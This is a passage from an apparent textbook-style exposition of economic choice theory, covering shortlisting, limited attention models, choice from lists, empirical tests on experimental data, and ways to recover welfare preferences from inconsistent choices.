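| {x, y} | soup, pasta | soup (x) |
| {y, z} | pasta | pasta (y) |
| {x, z} | soup, salad | salad (z) |
| {x, y, z} | soup, pasta | soup (x) |

These are Boris's four choices. He chooses salad over soup when only those two are available, but on the full menu the pasta eliminates the salad before he compares it with the soup.

The professor in the money pump may also be choosing in stages, first eliminating any contract that pays at least $1,000 less than another, then taking the one with the highest rank. He would then eliminate A whenever C is available, but choose by rank between A and B and between B and C. This procedure produces his cycle and predicts that he would take B if the dean offered all three at once.

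Manzini and Mariotti use a similar threshold to explain why people change their minds about waiting. Suppose someone values money 30% less for each year of delay. If one payment is worth at least 10 more to her than the other after this discount, she takes it. Otherwise she takes the larger sum. She prefers $100 now to $120 in a year, because the $120 is worth only 84 to her. If both payments are delayed by two more years, they are worth 49 and about 41. The difference is now less than 10, so she takes the $120. Someone who always chose the payment with the higher discounted value would take the $100 both times.

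### Two conditions on choices

Manzini and Mariotti prove that a choice function fits the rational shortlist method if and only if it satisfies two conditions:

- Expansion: if the agent chooses x from each of two menus, she also chooses x from the menu that combines them. For a choice function, this is the same as Sen's gamma.
- Weak WARP: if she chooses x from {x, y} and also from a larger menu containing both, she does not choose y from any menu in between.

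In their example of the second condition, a diner chooses steak when the menu has only steak and fish, and also when it adds a long list of pizzas. She should then not choose the fish when the menu has steak, fish and only a few of those pizzas. If the long list contains no reason to reject the steak, a part of that list contains none either.

A two-stage chooser must satisfy Expansion. Suppose she chooses x from both menu S and menu T. Every option on the combined menu comes from S or T, and none eliminated x at the first stage on those menus, so none does on the combined menu. Any other option from S that survives the first stage on the combined menu would also survive it on S, where it has fewer rivals, and x beat it there at the second stage. The same is true of options from T. So x survives both stages, and she chooses it from the combined menu.

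She must also satisfy Weak WARP. Under this condition, if she chooses x from {x, y} and from a larger menu containing both, she never chooses y from a menu in between. If x beats y at the first stage, x eliminates y from every menu that has both. If x beats y only at the second stage, her choice from the larger menu is needed to show that nothing on it eliminates x at the first stage. Every option on a menu in between is also on the larger menu, so x reaches the second stage there too and beats y.

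To prove the converse, Manzini and Mariotti construct two criteria from the choices. Option a beats b on the first criterion if the agent never chooses b when a is available, and on the second if she chooses a from {a, b}. Suppose she chooses x from menu S. No option in S eliminates x at the first stage, because she chose x when all of them were available. But the second stage would not select x if some option z that beats x in a pair remained after the first.

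Expansion and Weak WARP rule this out. If z survived the first stage, then for every other option on S there would be some menu containing that option from which she chose z. By Expansion, she would choose z from all these menus combined, which include everything on S. Since she also chooses z from {x, z}, Weak WARP implies that she would not choose x from S, but she does. So the first stage eliminates every option that beats x in a pair, and x wins the second stage.

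When some menus are missing from the data, the combined menu that Expansion refers to may be among them. If the data include the agent's choice from every pair of options, the tester can use a single condition instead. Suppose the agent chooses x from {x, y} and from each of several other menus. The agent must then never choose y from a menu that contains both x and y and whose other options each appear in at least one of those menus.

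### A decoy that no sequence of criteria can explain

Suppose a buyer choosing between two cars takes the $20,000 car (x) over either the $25,000 car (y) or the decoy (d), which is worse than y in every way. When all three are available, she takes y. This is the attraction effect in one person's choices, without probabilities. Carla's choices have the same form, with soup as x, pasta as y and salad as the decoy.

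The buyer violates Expansion, because she chooses x from {x, y} and from {x, d} but not from {x, y, d}. No set of criteria, however many it contains, can explain these choices. Since x wins both pairs, the criterion that decides each pair favors x, so neither y nor d can eliminate x when all three are available.

Politeness can lead to the same pattern. Manzini and Mariotti describe a hungry guest who never takes the largest piece of cake. He takes a small piece over a medium one when those are the only two, but takes the medium piece when there is also a large one.

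They also show that every choice function that violates WARP has a cycle among its pairs, fails to choose an option that wins all its pairs, or both. Criteria applied in a fixed sequence can explain only violations that include a cycle. Of the 18 inconsistent choice functions on three dishes, the rational shortlist method therefore explains the six with a cycle, like Boris's, but not the other twelve. Fewer than one in ten of the inconsistent people whom Akgün and Gerasimou studied fit the method exactly.

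With only three dishes, a person's choices can violate Expansion but not Weak WARP. Weak WARP compares choices from a pair, a larger menu and a menu in between, so testing it takes at least four dishes.

### More than two criteria

A commuter choosing a route to work might consider traffic, then length, then scenery. With a third criterion, her choices can violate Weak WARP. An example from Manzini and Mariotti can be adapted to the canteen by adding bread to the menu. A customer chooses soup over salad when those are the only options, and soup again from the full menu of four dishes, but chooses salad when the options are soup, salad and bread. Three criteria can produce these choices, but two cannot.

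The 2007 article gives a test for three criteria. The tester guesses which pairs the first criterion decides, applies it to every menu, and checks whether two further criteria can explain the choices from the options that remain. If they can't, she tries another guess. With four options there are 64 possible guesses, though the choices rule out many of them. Manzini and Mariotti left the general problem open for longer sequences.

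Apesteguia and Ballester (2013), in *Choice by sequential procedures*, found a simpler description. They prove that if no criterion contains a cycle, a sequence of any length is equivalent to comparing options two at a time in a fixed order of pairs. At each step the agent discards the loser, and she skips a pair if she has already discarded one of its members. The customer who likes bread could use this order:

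1. Pasta beats bread.
2. Pasta beats salad.
3. Soup beats pasta.
4. Bread beats soup.
5. Salad beats bread.
6. Soup beats salad.

On the full menu, pasta eliminates bread and salad, then soup eliminates pasta. Without pasta, bread eliminates soup at step 4, and salad eliminates bread at step 5. When only soup and salad are available, step 6 determines the choice.

To test for such an order, the tester looks for a pair whose loser can be removed from any menu containing both options without changing the choice. Pasta and salad are such a pair for Boris, because he takes soup from the full menu and still takes it when salad is removed. Starting with soup and pasta would fail, since removing pasta leaves soup and salad, from which he takes salad. Starting with soup and salad would also fail, so the first comparison must be between pasta and salad.

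With more dishes, the tester sets aside the menus containing the first pair, looks for a second pair that works on the rest, and continues in the same way. If several pairs work at some step, she can pick any of them, because a valid order stays valid when a pair that works is moved earlier. She therefore doesn't need to try all the orders, of which there are more than 10⁵⁶ for the 45 pairs of ten dishes. For Carla, no pair works even at the first step.

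Any order of pairs fits the choices of someone who maximizes a preference ordering. Three dishes form three pairs, which can be put in six orders. All six fit Anna's choices, and two fit Boris's. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest that the number of orders that fit could measure rationality.

Long sequences of criteria can explain slightly more if the criteria may contain cycles. Allowing a cycle in the first criterion does not help two-stage choice explain more, because the criterion would then eliminate every option on a menu made up of the options in the cycle.

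### What the choices reveal about the criteria

A tester may know that some pair of criteria fits the choices without knowing which pair. Akgün and Gerasimou count twelve pairs of criteria that produce Boris's four choices. In all twelve, pasta beats salad by the first criterion and salad beats soup by the second, so his choices reveal those two comparisons, but not whether soup beats pasta by the first criterion, the second or both. Dutta and Horan (2015), in *Inferring Rationales from Choice*, study in general what choices reveal about the criteria, and argue that economists need to know this before they can judge what is good for someone who chooses this way.

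The tester can learn more by assuming that the criteria are transitive. Au and Kawai (2011), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice with Transitive Rationales*, assume that the first criterion is transitive but may leave some options unranked against each other, and that the second is a full preference ordering. Only one of the twelve pairs of criteria, value for money followed by health, meets these conditions.

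The tester can work out from the choices at which stage soup beat pasta. Suppose soup beat pasta by a transitive first criterion. Soup would also beat everything that pasta beats by that criterion, so removing pasta from a menu with soup would never change the choice. But when the canteen removes pasta from the full menu, Boris switches from soup to salad. Soup must therefore have beaten pasta at the second stage.

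He also takes salad over soup, and removing soup from the full menu changes his choice. By the same reasoning, the second criterion ranks salad above soup, so its full order is salad, soup, pasta. Since he takes pasta over salad, pasta must beat salad at the first stage.

Au and Kawai prove that criteria of this kind fit the choices if and only if the choices satisfy Expansion and Weak WARP and the comparisons revealed in this way do not form a cycle. They give an example with four options in which the choices satisfy Expansion and Weak WARP but the comparisons form a cycle. Two criteria can still produce those choices, but the first is not transitive. Under that criterion, x beats y and y beats z, but x does not beat z.

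An agent's choices reveal less about her criteria when they are consistent. Anna may have no first criterion and rank soup above pasta above salad at the second stage. Or her first criterion may already give that order, in which case she never uses the second, and it could be anything. Boris's inconsistency lets the tester separate his two criteria, but it does not show which of them is his preference. He may care about health and use value for money to screen options, or care about value for money and use health to break ties.

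### Other ways to make a shortlist

Several related procedures can explain Carla's choices, although the rational shortlist method cannot. Their second stage is similar to that method's, but the agent forms the shortlist differently.

In a further model by Manzini and Mariotti, the agent can eliminate whole categories, because the first criterion compares groups of similar options instead of single ones. Suppose Carla thinks of pasta and salad together as an Italian lunch, which she prefers to soup, although she prefers soup to either dish alone. When the canteen has all three, she eliminates soup and then takes pasta over salad. Choices fit this model if and only if they satisfy Weak WARP, so the model can explain any choices among three options.

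Vadim Cherepanov, Timothy Feddersen and Alvaro Sandroni proposed a theory, published in 2013, in which an agent may choose only what she can justify. As Au and Kawai describe it, the agent has several criteria, and an option stays on the shortlist if it is the best available by at least one of them. Suppose Carla likes soup best, then pasta, then salad, but feels she must be able to defend her lunch as either the cheapest or the most filling. Salad is the cheapest and pasta the most filling, with soup second on both counts. From either pair that includes soup, she can defend the soup and takes it. On the full menu she cannot defend it, so she takes pasta. In the rational shortlist method, an option has to survive every comparison by the first criterion, whereas here it has to be the best by only one of several criteria.

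Carla may instead reject only the worst options in the first stage. *Choice by Rejection* (Bhardwaj and Manocha, 2021) studies an agent who eliminates any option that loses to something on the menu and beats nothing on it. Suppose Carla's first criterion ranks soup above pasta above salad, but by her second she likes pasta best. When the menu has only soup and pasta, she rejects the pasta and chooses the soup. On the full menu, the pasta beats the salad, so it reaches the second stage and wins. Adding the salad switches her choice from soup to pasta, as a decoy would.

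Rejecting the worst can also make an agent switch back and forth between two options as the menu grows, which Weak WARP forbids. In an example from Bhardwaj and Manocha, a university department ranks four job applicants in the order x, y, z, w, but first rejects those with the weakest publications. On publications, z beats x and x beats w, but the department cannot compare y, who works in another field, with the others. From x and y, it hires x. When z also applies, x has the weakest publications among the applicants the department can compare, so it rejects x and hires y. When w applies too, the department rejects only w at the first stage and hires x.

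The table shows which choice patterns each procedure can explain.

| First stage | A cycle like Boris's | A decoy effect like Carla's | x, then y, then x again as the menu grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One criterion, keeping only unbeaten options | Yes | No | No |
| Several criteria in sequence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Categories | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only justifiable options | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rejecting only the worst | Yes | Yes | Yes |

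The choices of Boris and Carla do not distinguish between the last three procedures, but other choices from three options can. Suppose someone chooses soup over pasta, and either over salad, but chooses salad when all three are available. She may be choosing by category, but cannot be rejecting only the worst. Choosing by category and choosing what she can justify have the same entries, so telling them apart requires other choices, or evidence about how she groups the options and what reasons she would give.

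### Lists and satisficing

People also often consider options in the order they find them. A customer reading the canteen's board from the top may take the first dish she likes. The tester then needs to record the order of the dishes as well as which dishes were available.

In a 2006 article, Rubinstein and Salant proposed a theory of choice from lists, which are menus whose options come in an order. Their main condition extends the one on removing unchosen options to lists. If the canteen erases a dish that the customer did not choose and leaves the others in the same order, her choice stays the same. They proved that an agent who satisfies this condition acts as if she had a preference ordering with ties and, for each group of tied options, a fixed rule to take either the first or the last on the list.

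Suppose a customer likes soup and pasta equally, prefers both to salad, and takes whichever of the two is listed first on the menu board. On a day without salad, the board lists pasta above soup, and she takes pasta. On a day with all three, it lists soup above pasta, and she takes soup. A tester who ignored the order would record a violation of WARP.

Satisficing, a term the American economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s, means searching until one finds an option that is good enough. The employer who interviews candidates alphabetically and hires the first satisfactory one is satisficing. Her choices are rationalizable because the order never changes. If the order varied, she might hire one of two satisfactory candidates on one occasion and the other on the next. In Rubinstein and Salant's theory, she sorts candidates into two groups, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and ranks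 all those within a group equally. She hires the first satisfactory candidate or, if there is none, the last unsatisfactory one.

Final choices alone may not show whether someone is satisficing or has compared every option, so Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin recorded the search too in an experiment published in 2011. Each option was an amount of money written as a sum in words, so subjects all wanted the largest amount but needed time to work out which it was. Subjects could change their selection as often as they liked. The experimenters paid them for the option they had selected at a random moment, which gave them a reason to select the best option found so far.

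The record of selections allows two tests. If a subject understands each sum she works out, she should switch only to larger amounts. If she is satisficing, she should keep searching until she finds an amount above some level, then stop. Caplin and colleagues found that most subjects searched one option at a time and stopped at such a level. The level changed with the number of options and the difficulty of the sums, so a level estimated in one setting may not apply in another.

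### Why the number of orderings needs a limit

Kalai and colleagues also allow an agent several standards, but the agent uses only one for each choice and can change it from menu to menu. Two orderings explain Carla's choices. For the pairs, she uses an ordering that ranks soup first, pasta second and salad third. For the full menu, she uses any ordering with pasta on top. A two-stage chooser has to apply both criteria to every menu in the same order, so two stages cannot explain her choices.

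If the number of orderings has no limit, a tester can give each menu its own ordering, which has the same effect as describing each dish by the menu it came from. Kalai and colleagues compare this to adding the state of the world to the description of the options. The tester then cannot predict the choice from an unseen menu, since that menu may need a new ordering.

Limiting the number of orderings to a few makes the theory testable again. With ten dishes, nine orderings can explain any choices, but two orderings allow at most two possible choices from each menu and can explain fewer than one in 10³⁷⁰ of the possible choice functions. With three dishes, two orderings can explain every choice function, whereas the rational shortlist method can explain only twelve of the 24, including the six that satisfy WARP. If Boris and Carla each chose only from the four menus that contain at least two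 of the three dishes, the tester could reject the shortlist method for Carla but could not reject two orderings for either of them.

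## Testing for limited attention and comparing the explanations

Someone who chooses in stages looks at every dish before ruling some out, but a customer with limited attention never considers some of the dishes, perhaps because she did not read the whole board. The dishes she considers form her consideration set, and she chooses the best of them according to a single preference ordering. If few people buy the salad, the canteen would like to know whether they dislike it or overlook it, so that it can decide whether to change the recipe or put up a bigger sign.

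Without further assumptions, limited attention can explain any choice, because the tester can say that the customer noticed only the dish she took, whatever she prefers. Economists therefore restrict how the consideration set may change from one menu to another.

### Two models of attention

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that removing an option the agent has not noticed leaves her consideration set unchanged. They call a rule with this property an attention filter. In symbols, if Γ(S) is the consideration set on menu S, and x is in S but not in Γ(S), then Γ(S \ {x}) = Γ(S).

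A customer who doesn't know that a dish exists cannot react when it runs out. The condition also holds for many shortcuts, such as looking only at the first page of search results, or considering only the cheapest car, the safest car and the most fuel-efficient car. It holds too for someone who decides rationally which options are worth inspecting, because losing an option she had already decided to ignore gives her no reason to inspect different ones. The exception is when the menu itself carries information, as in the frog's legs example.

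*When more is less* (Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2017) studies a different restriction, called a competition filter. An agent who notices an option on a menu still notices it when other options are removed. For example, a shopper who spots a jar of jam on a crowded shelf will also spot it when the shelf is half empty.

Neither condition implies the other. Suppose a customer reads a board of three dishes in full, but only the first two lines of a board of four. If the fourth dish, which she hadn't noticed, runs out, she now notices the third. She has a competition filter but not an attention filter. A cyclist who visits only the shop with the most bikes has an attention filter but not a competition filter. If that shop sells enough bikes that another shop has more, she goes to the other shop and no longer sees the bikes left in the first.

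### What each model reveals

Suppose removing y from a menu changes the agent's choice from x to something else. If her consideration sets form an attention filter, she must have noticed y, because removing an unnoticed option would have left her consideration set, and therefore her choice, the same. She noticed y and still chose x, so she prefers x to y.

Boris takes soup (x) from the full menu, but salad (z) when the pasta (y) runs out. He therefore noticed the pasta and prefers soup to it. Removing the salad doesn't change his choice, so under the model his choices don't reveal where salad ranks for him. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that this rule, together with transitivity, identifies every preference that choices can reveal under their model.

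With a competition filter, the tester reasons from the larger menu to the smaller one. Boris took soup from the full menu, so he noticed it there. He must also have noticed it on {x, z}, but he took salad, so he prefers salad to soup. This time the tester cannot rank the pasta.

| | Attention filter | Competition filter | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boris | Soup above pasta | Salad above soup | Salad, soup, pasta |
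| Carla | Pasta above salad | Soup above pasta | Soup, pasta, salad |

Akgün and Gerasimou list every combination of an ordering and consideration sets that produces Boris's four choices. Eleven have an attention filter, six have a competition filter, and only one has both. In that one, Boris likes salad best, then soup, then pasta, but overlooks the salad whenever pasta is available.

Ruling out salad on value for money and then choosing the healthiest dish would produce the same choices. If a two-stage chooser's first criterion is transitive and the second is a full ordering, the options that survive the first stage form an attention filter. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that many other models of choice are also special cases of limited attention. So we cannot tell from Boris's choices alone whether he rejected the salad or never saw it.

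Anna's choices reveal nothing under either model. She may have noticed only the dish she took each time, in which case any ordering fits.

Boris's cycle also raises a doubt about limited attention as an explanation. No ordering agrees with all three of his choices from pairs, so if limited attention explains them, he overlooked one of only two dishes on at least one menu. Carla needs to overlook something only when the board lists three dishes. If the tester assumes that people always notice at least two options, she can reject limited attention for Boris but not for Carla. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, add a minimum of this kind, called an attention floor, because an observer can infer so little from the standard version of the model.

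### The axiom and what it rules out

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay's axiom is a weaker form of WARP. For every set of options S, there must be an option x* in S that the agent chooses from any menu T containing x*, provided that her choice from T belongs to S and that removing x* from T would change her choice. The second condition, which ordinary WARP lacks, ensures that she noticed x*.

Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that choices from all menus fit their model if and only if they satisfy this axiom. To check it, the tester draws an arrow from the chosen option to every other option whose removal changes the choice. The axiom holds exactly when the arrows form no cycle.

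If the arrows form no cycle, the tester can extend them to a full ordering and suppose that the agent notices only her choice and the available options ranked below it. Any unnoticed option then ranks above her choice, so no arrow runs from her choice to that option. Removing the option therefore changes neither her choice nor her consideration set, as the model requires.

With three dishes, every arrow starts from the choice on the full menu, so a cycle is impossible and the model fits all 24 choice functions. The competition filter fits them all too. A test needs at least four options. Suppose the canteen adds bread and a customer makes these choices:

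| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| Soup, pasta, salad | Soup |
| Soup, salad | Salad |
| Soup, pasta, bread | Pasta |
| Pasta, bread | Bread |

Removing pasta from the first menu changes her choice, so she prefers soup to pasta. Removing soup from the third menu also changes her choice, so she prefers pasta to soup. These conclusions contradict each other, so no attention filter can explain her choices. A competition filter can explain them if she prefers salad to soup and bread to pasta.

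Attention filters can explain some choices that competition filters and the rational shortlist method cannot. In a 2009 experiment by Erich Teppan and Alexander Felfernig, people who saw a decoy for each of two options chose as if there were no decoys. If one person takes x from {x, y}, switches to y when y's decoy is added, and returns to x when x's decoy is added as well, she violates Weak WARP. An attention filter can explain her choices, which then reveal that she prefers each option to its own decoy.

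Attention may also vary from day to day. *Reference Dependence and Random Attention* (Kovach and Suleymanov, 2023) compares models in which the agent always notices the status quo and notices the other options by chance. In the simplest model, she notices each of the other options with a fixed probability. Suppose a customer likes pasta best, then soup, then salad, and salad, her usual order, is the status quo. If she notices pasta half the time and soup 80% of the time, she takes pasta with probability 0.5, soup with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and salad with probability 0.1. Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2024) point out that with fixed probabilities, people cannot be more likely to notice an option when the menu is shorter. Another model in Kovach and Suleymanov's comparison gives each possible consideration set a weight, and can produce choice overload.

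### Comparing the models on the same people

Akgün and Gerasimou compared shortlisting and the two attention models on data from experiments that Paola Manzini ran with members of Ravelry, a social network for knitters. In the first, 277 people chose from all 11 menus that can be made from four knitted dresses. In the second, 336 people chose among five ponchos, but saw only 16 of the 26 possible menus: the ten pairs, the five menus of four, and the full set. Everyone received a knitting pattern, and some randomly selected people also received yarn.

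A single preference ordering fitted the choices of 195 people (70.4%) in the dress experiment and 169 (50.3%) in the poncho experiment, leaving 82 and 167 people whose choices it could not explain. The table shows how many of these remaining people each model fits perfectly, and how many of 10,000 simulated random choosers it also fits. Shortlisting here means the version with transitive criteria.

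| Experiment and model | People who fit | Random choosers who fit | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresses: shortlisting | 4.9% | 0.77% | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Dresses: attention filter | 91.5% | 36.9% | 54.6 | 2.5 |
| Dresses: competition filter | 62.2% | 34.7% | 27.5 | 1.8 |
| Ponchos: shortlisting | 9.0% | 0.16% | 8.8 | 56 |
| Ponchos: attention filter | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Ponchos: competition filter | 62.3% | 20.9% | 41.3 | 3.0 |

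If the criteria need not be transitive, shortlisting fits one more person in the poncho experiment and no more in the dress experiment. Between them, the three models fit 77 of the 82 people in the dress experiment.

The attention filter fits everyone in the poncho experiment because Manzini did not offer any menus of three. The model's condition compares a menu with the same menu minus one option, so without menus of three, nothing links a choice from four ponchos to a choice from two. The full set can still be compared with the menus of four, but these comparisons cannot form a cycle, because each one ranks the poncho chosen from the full set above another. Any choices would have passed the test, so passing it is no evidence for the model. The competition filter can be tested on these menus because its condition links a menu directly to every smaller menu within it. A person who chooses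 a poncho from four must also notice it in each pair that contains it.

The difference in the table is Selten's measure of predictive success. He also proposed the ratio, which divides the share of people who fit by the share of random choosers who fit. An attention model ranks first in both experiments by the difference, but shortlisting ranks first in both by the ratio.

If a model fits few people, the difference can't be large, but the ratio can be very large if random choosers almost never fit the model. The difference is more useful for finding a model that fits most inconsistent people, and the ratio for judging whether a particular fit is likely to be luck. However, the high ratios for shortlisting are based on few people. Only four fitted it in the dress experiment, and with one fewer the ratio would have been 4.8 instead of 6.3.

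### One ordering with a few mistakes

Alternatively, these people may have a single preference ordering and sometimes make mistakes. Using the Houtman–Maks score, Akgün and Gerasimou found that changing one choice is enough to make the choices of 68.3% of the 82 people in the dress experiment fit an ordering. Changing one or two is enough for 79.6% of the 167 people in the poncho experiment. Fewer than 2.5% of random choosers come this close to an ordering.

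The attention models fail the same check for every person, because at least a fifth of random choosers fit each model perfectly, so even a perfect fit is unremarkable. Everyone who fits shortlisting perfectly passes. In the poncho experiment, so do another 93 people who would fit the transitive version after one change, which makes shortlisting with an occasional mistake a serious rival explanation there.

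A noisy ordering also gives a more definite answer about what people prefer. Usually only one ordering comes closest to a person's choices, and the average is about 1.5 in the dress experiment and 1.6 in the poncho experiment. The other models leave many more explanations open, even after the tester discards any attention explanation that has the same ordering as another but smaller consideration sets, and any shortlisting explanation whose criteria make fewer comparisons:

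| Average number of remaining explanations | Dresses | Ponchos |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy single ordering | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Shortlisting with transitive criteria | 4 | 32 |
| Attention filter | 8 | 79 |
| Competition filter | 11 | 53 |

For Boris, only ranking soup over pasta over salad fits all but one of his choices, whereas each attention model allows three rankings. Offering him soup and salad several more times would show whether he took the salad by a slip, because a slip should seldom recur.

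### When some menus are missing

Few data sets include every menu. *Bounded rationality and limited data sets* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2021) argues that several earlier studies handled missing menus wrongly because they checked a theory's conditions only on the menus in the data. A correct test also checks whether the observed choices can be extended to the unobserved menus without violating the theory.

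For a preference ordering, this makes no difference, since the same ordering gives a choice from any new menu. For limited attention, it does. In their example, an agent makes six choices:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| {a, e} | e |
| {e, f} | f |
| {a, b, d} | d |
| {a, d, e} | a |
| {b, d, e} | b |
| {b, e, f} | e |

Removing d from {a, d, e} changes the choice from a to e, so the agent prefers a to d. Similarly, removing b from {b, e, f} shows that the agent prefers e to b. These two preferences do not conflict, and an ordering with suitable consideration sets fits all six choices.

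No attention filter can explain the six choices, because they imply contradictory choices from {b, d}, a set that is not in the data. The agent took d from {a, b, d} despite preferring a, so it cannot have noticed a, and with a removed it would still choose d from {b, d}. The agent also took b from {b, d, e} despite preferring e, so it cannot have noticed e, and with e removed it would still choose b from {b, d}.

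The poncho experiment has the same problem, because Akgün and Gerasimou's test applies the attention-filter condition only to menus that people saw. Suppose someone chooses a certain poncho from all five, but never from a menu of four that contains it. Removing any other poncho changes her choice, so under the model she must like this one best. She must then have overlooked it on the menus of four, so removing it from them would not change her choice. From this, the tester can infer her choice from every menu of three of the other four ponchos. Together with the choices already in the data, these form a complete set for those four.

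In the dress simulations, 63% of random choosers with four options and complete data do not fit the model. A random chooser has a (3/4)⁴, or 32%, chance of never taking her first choice from the menus of four. So at least 20% of random choosers would fail a test that covered the missing menus. The model therefore rules out some behaviour in the poncho experiment, but nobody has reported how many of the 167 people would fail this stricter test.

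### How hard the models are to test

Even with four options, there are more than 630 million combinations of an ordering and consideration sets to search. Some models can be tested without searching them all. Akgün and Gerasimou report that Thomas Demuynck constructed an algorithm in 2011 that tests shortlisting, pass or fail, in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of options. Finding how far someone's choices are from fitting, or listing every explanation that does fit, takes more computation.

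De Clippel and Rozen prove that when data are incomplete and an explanation must also cover the missing menus, testing limited attention or shortlisting is NP-hard in general. A fast method that always worked would also solve a large class of famously difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Testing for limited attention is difficult because some choices reveal only that at least one of several preferences holds. Suppose an agent with an attention filter takes a from {a, b, d, e} but b from {a, b}. If she preferred both d and e to a, she would have chosen a from the larger menu only because she noticed neither, and removing them would not have changed her choice. So she prefers a to at least one of them, but the tester cannot tell which. With many such choices, the tester may have to try a huge number of combinations of possible preferences to find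 one without a cycle.

Competition filters avoid this problem because each clue is a direct comparison between two options. If the agent chooses x from a larger menu but y from a smaller one that still contains x, the tester draws an arrow from y to x. She then looks for a cycle, as with SARP. The test is valid even when some menus are missing from the data.

An experimenter can also make the other two models easy to test by choosing the right menus. For attention filters, whenever two menus produce a violation of WARP, the data should include the menu of options they share. Any two menus of four ponchos share three, so the ten menus of three missing from that experiment would have made limited attention easy to test. For shortlisting, the data should include every pair, and every menu of three options whose pairwise choices form a cycle.

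### Evidence besides choices

Eye tracking, records of mouse movements and shopping websites' logs can show which options a person looked at. According to Boccardi, a 2012 study by De Los Santos and colleagues used web-browsing data to show that online shoppers consider relatively few websites. A tester who knows that someone considered y and still chose x can infer that the person prefers x to y without waiting for a choice to change.

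The tester could record where Boris looks, then point out every dish and ask him to choose again. The results could separate explanations that fit his original choices equally well.

| Explanation | Dish he doesn't look at | Choice from {x, z} after the reminder | Choice from {x, y, z} after the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes soup best, then pasta, but overlooks soup beside salad | Soup on {x, z} | Soup | Soup |
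| Likes salad best, then soup, but overlooks salad beside pasta | Salad on {y, z} and {x, y, z} | Salad | Salad |
| Rules out salad on value when there is pasta | None | Salad | Soup |
| Likes soup best, then pasta, and made a slip | None | Usually soup | Usually soup |

The reminder separates the second and third explanations, which choices from the original menus cannot do. The first and last both predict soup even with the reminder, but the record of where he looked separates them.

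However, where Boris looks does not always show what he considers. He might glance at the salad without taking it in, or know the menu so well that he considers the salad without looking. He might also skip the salad because he already knows he dislikes it, so that his inattention results from his preference. Masatlioglu and colleagues accept this possibility, and say that an observer who wants to account for it needs a more specific theory of how people come to notice options.

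Evidence about preferences can also help the tester infer what someone noticed. If Boris says in a survey that he likes soup better than salad, and the tester believes him, then under either attention model he must have overlooked the soup when he chose salad from {x, z}. A competition filter doesn't allow this, because he noticed soup on the full menu. So the survey answer would rule out the competition filter for Boris, which his choices alone could not do.

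## Recovering preferences from inconsistent choices

Suppose the canteen wants to pick a standing order for every regular who has not set one. It should pick soup for Anna, because her choices fit an ordering with soup on top. Boris's choices fit no ordering, but the canteen still has to serve him something. A regulator setting a default pension plan for people with inconsistent choices has the same problem. Economists disagree about whether to trust all of Boris's choices, work out how he made them, or treat some of them as mistakes.

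### Trusting every choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that needs no theory of how the agent chooses. Roughly, x is better than y for her if she never chooses y when x is available. They call this relation unambiguous choice.

Boris never takes pasta when he could have soup, or salad when he could have pasta. The rule therefore ranks soup above pasta and pasta above salad. It does not rank soup against salad, because he takes salad from {x, z} and soup from the full menu. The canteen cannot infer by transitivity that he prefers soup to salad, since unambiguous choice need not be transitive. For Carla, the rule ranks soup and pasta above salad but does not rank soup against pasta.

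Unambiguous choice has no cycles if the data include the right menus. Suppose soup were better than pasta, pasta better than salad, and salad better than soup. Every dish on the full menu would then have a better one available, so by the rule the agent could never choose any of them. But she does choose one, so the cycle is impossible. The argument depends on observing her choice from the full menu. If the observer had seen only Boris's choices from pairs, the relation would have contained a cycle.

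Without cycles, every menu has at least one option that no other option on it beats, so an adviser always has something to recommend. For Boris, the adviser would recommend soup from the full menu, and could recommend either soup or salad when only those two are left.

Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion can rank more options without overruling some choice. If a criterion ranks soup above salad for Boris, it implies that he chose badly when he took salad from {x, z}. The same happens with any comparison that unambiguous choice leaves out, because the agent has at some point chosen the supposedly worse option when the better one was available.

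Because the rule never overrules a choice, it may rank very little. Once the observer has seen a choice between two options, further choices can only remove the ranking of those two. If a customer chooses soup over pasta 99 times and pasta over soup once, the rule no longer ranks them. If she keeps whatever standing order the canteen gives her, she chooses every dish at some point when the others are available, so the rule ranks nothing and a regulator cannot use it to decide which default suits her.

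An observer can rank more of the options if she has a good reason to set a choice aside. If she has evidence that Boris took the salad because of a false rumour about shellfish in the soup, she can leave that choice out and use the remaining three to rank soup above pasta and pasta above salad.

### Working out the procedure first

Boris might also like salad best but overlook it whenever pasta is available. He would then choose pasta without considering salad, and the rule would rank the two in the wrong order. Economists who favour a model-based approach therefore want to know how a person chose before they infer what is better for that person.

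Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, consider a person whose choices reveal different preference orderings under circumstances that don't affect what she gets, such as the order in which dishes are listed on a menu board. They assume that a mental process distorts a single underlying ordering, and work out what the observed orderings reveal about it when that process is satisficing or involves small errors in judging the options.

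A model of errors can help recover a preference from inconsistent choices. Suppose a customer's choices show the ordering pasta, soup, salad on some days and soup, salad, pasta on others. Both orderings place soup above salad, but they differ on every other pair, so unambiguous choice ranks only soup and salad. Now suppose the observer knows that each ordering differs from the true one by at most one swap of neighbouring dishes. Only soup, pasta, salad is that close to both, so it must be the customer's true ordering, although her choices never displayed it.

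Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay apply the same approach to limited attention. In their model, the only preference Boris's choices reveal is for soup over pasta.

### Choosing the closest ordering

Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index can also recover a preference. The observer picks the ordering with the lowest score and treats the choices that do not fit it as mistakes. For Boris, the ordering soup, pasta, salad has a score of 1 and every other ordering has a score of at least 2, so the observer treats his choice of salad over soup as the mistake.

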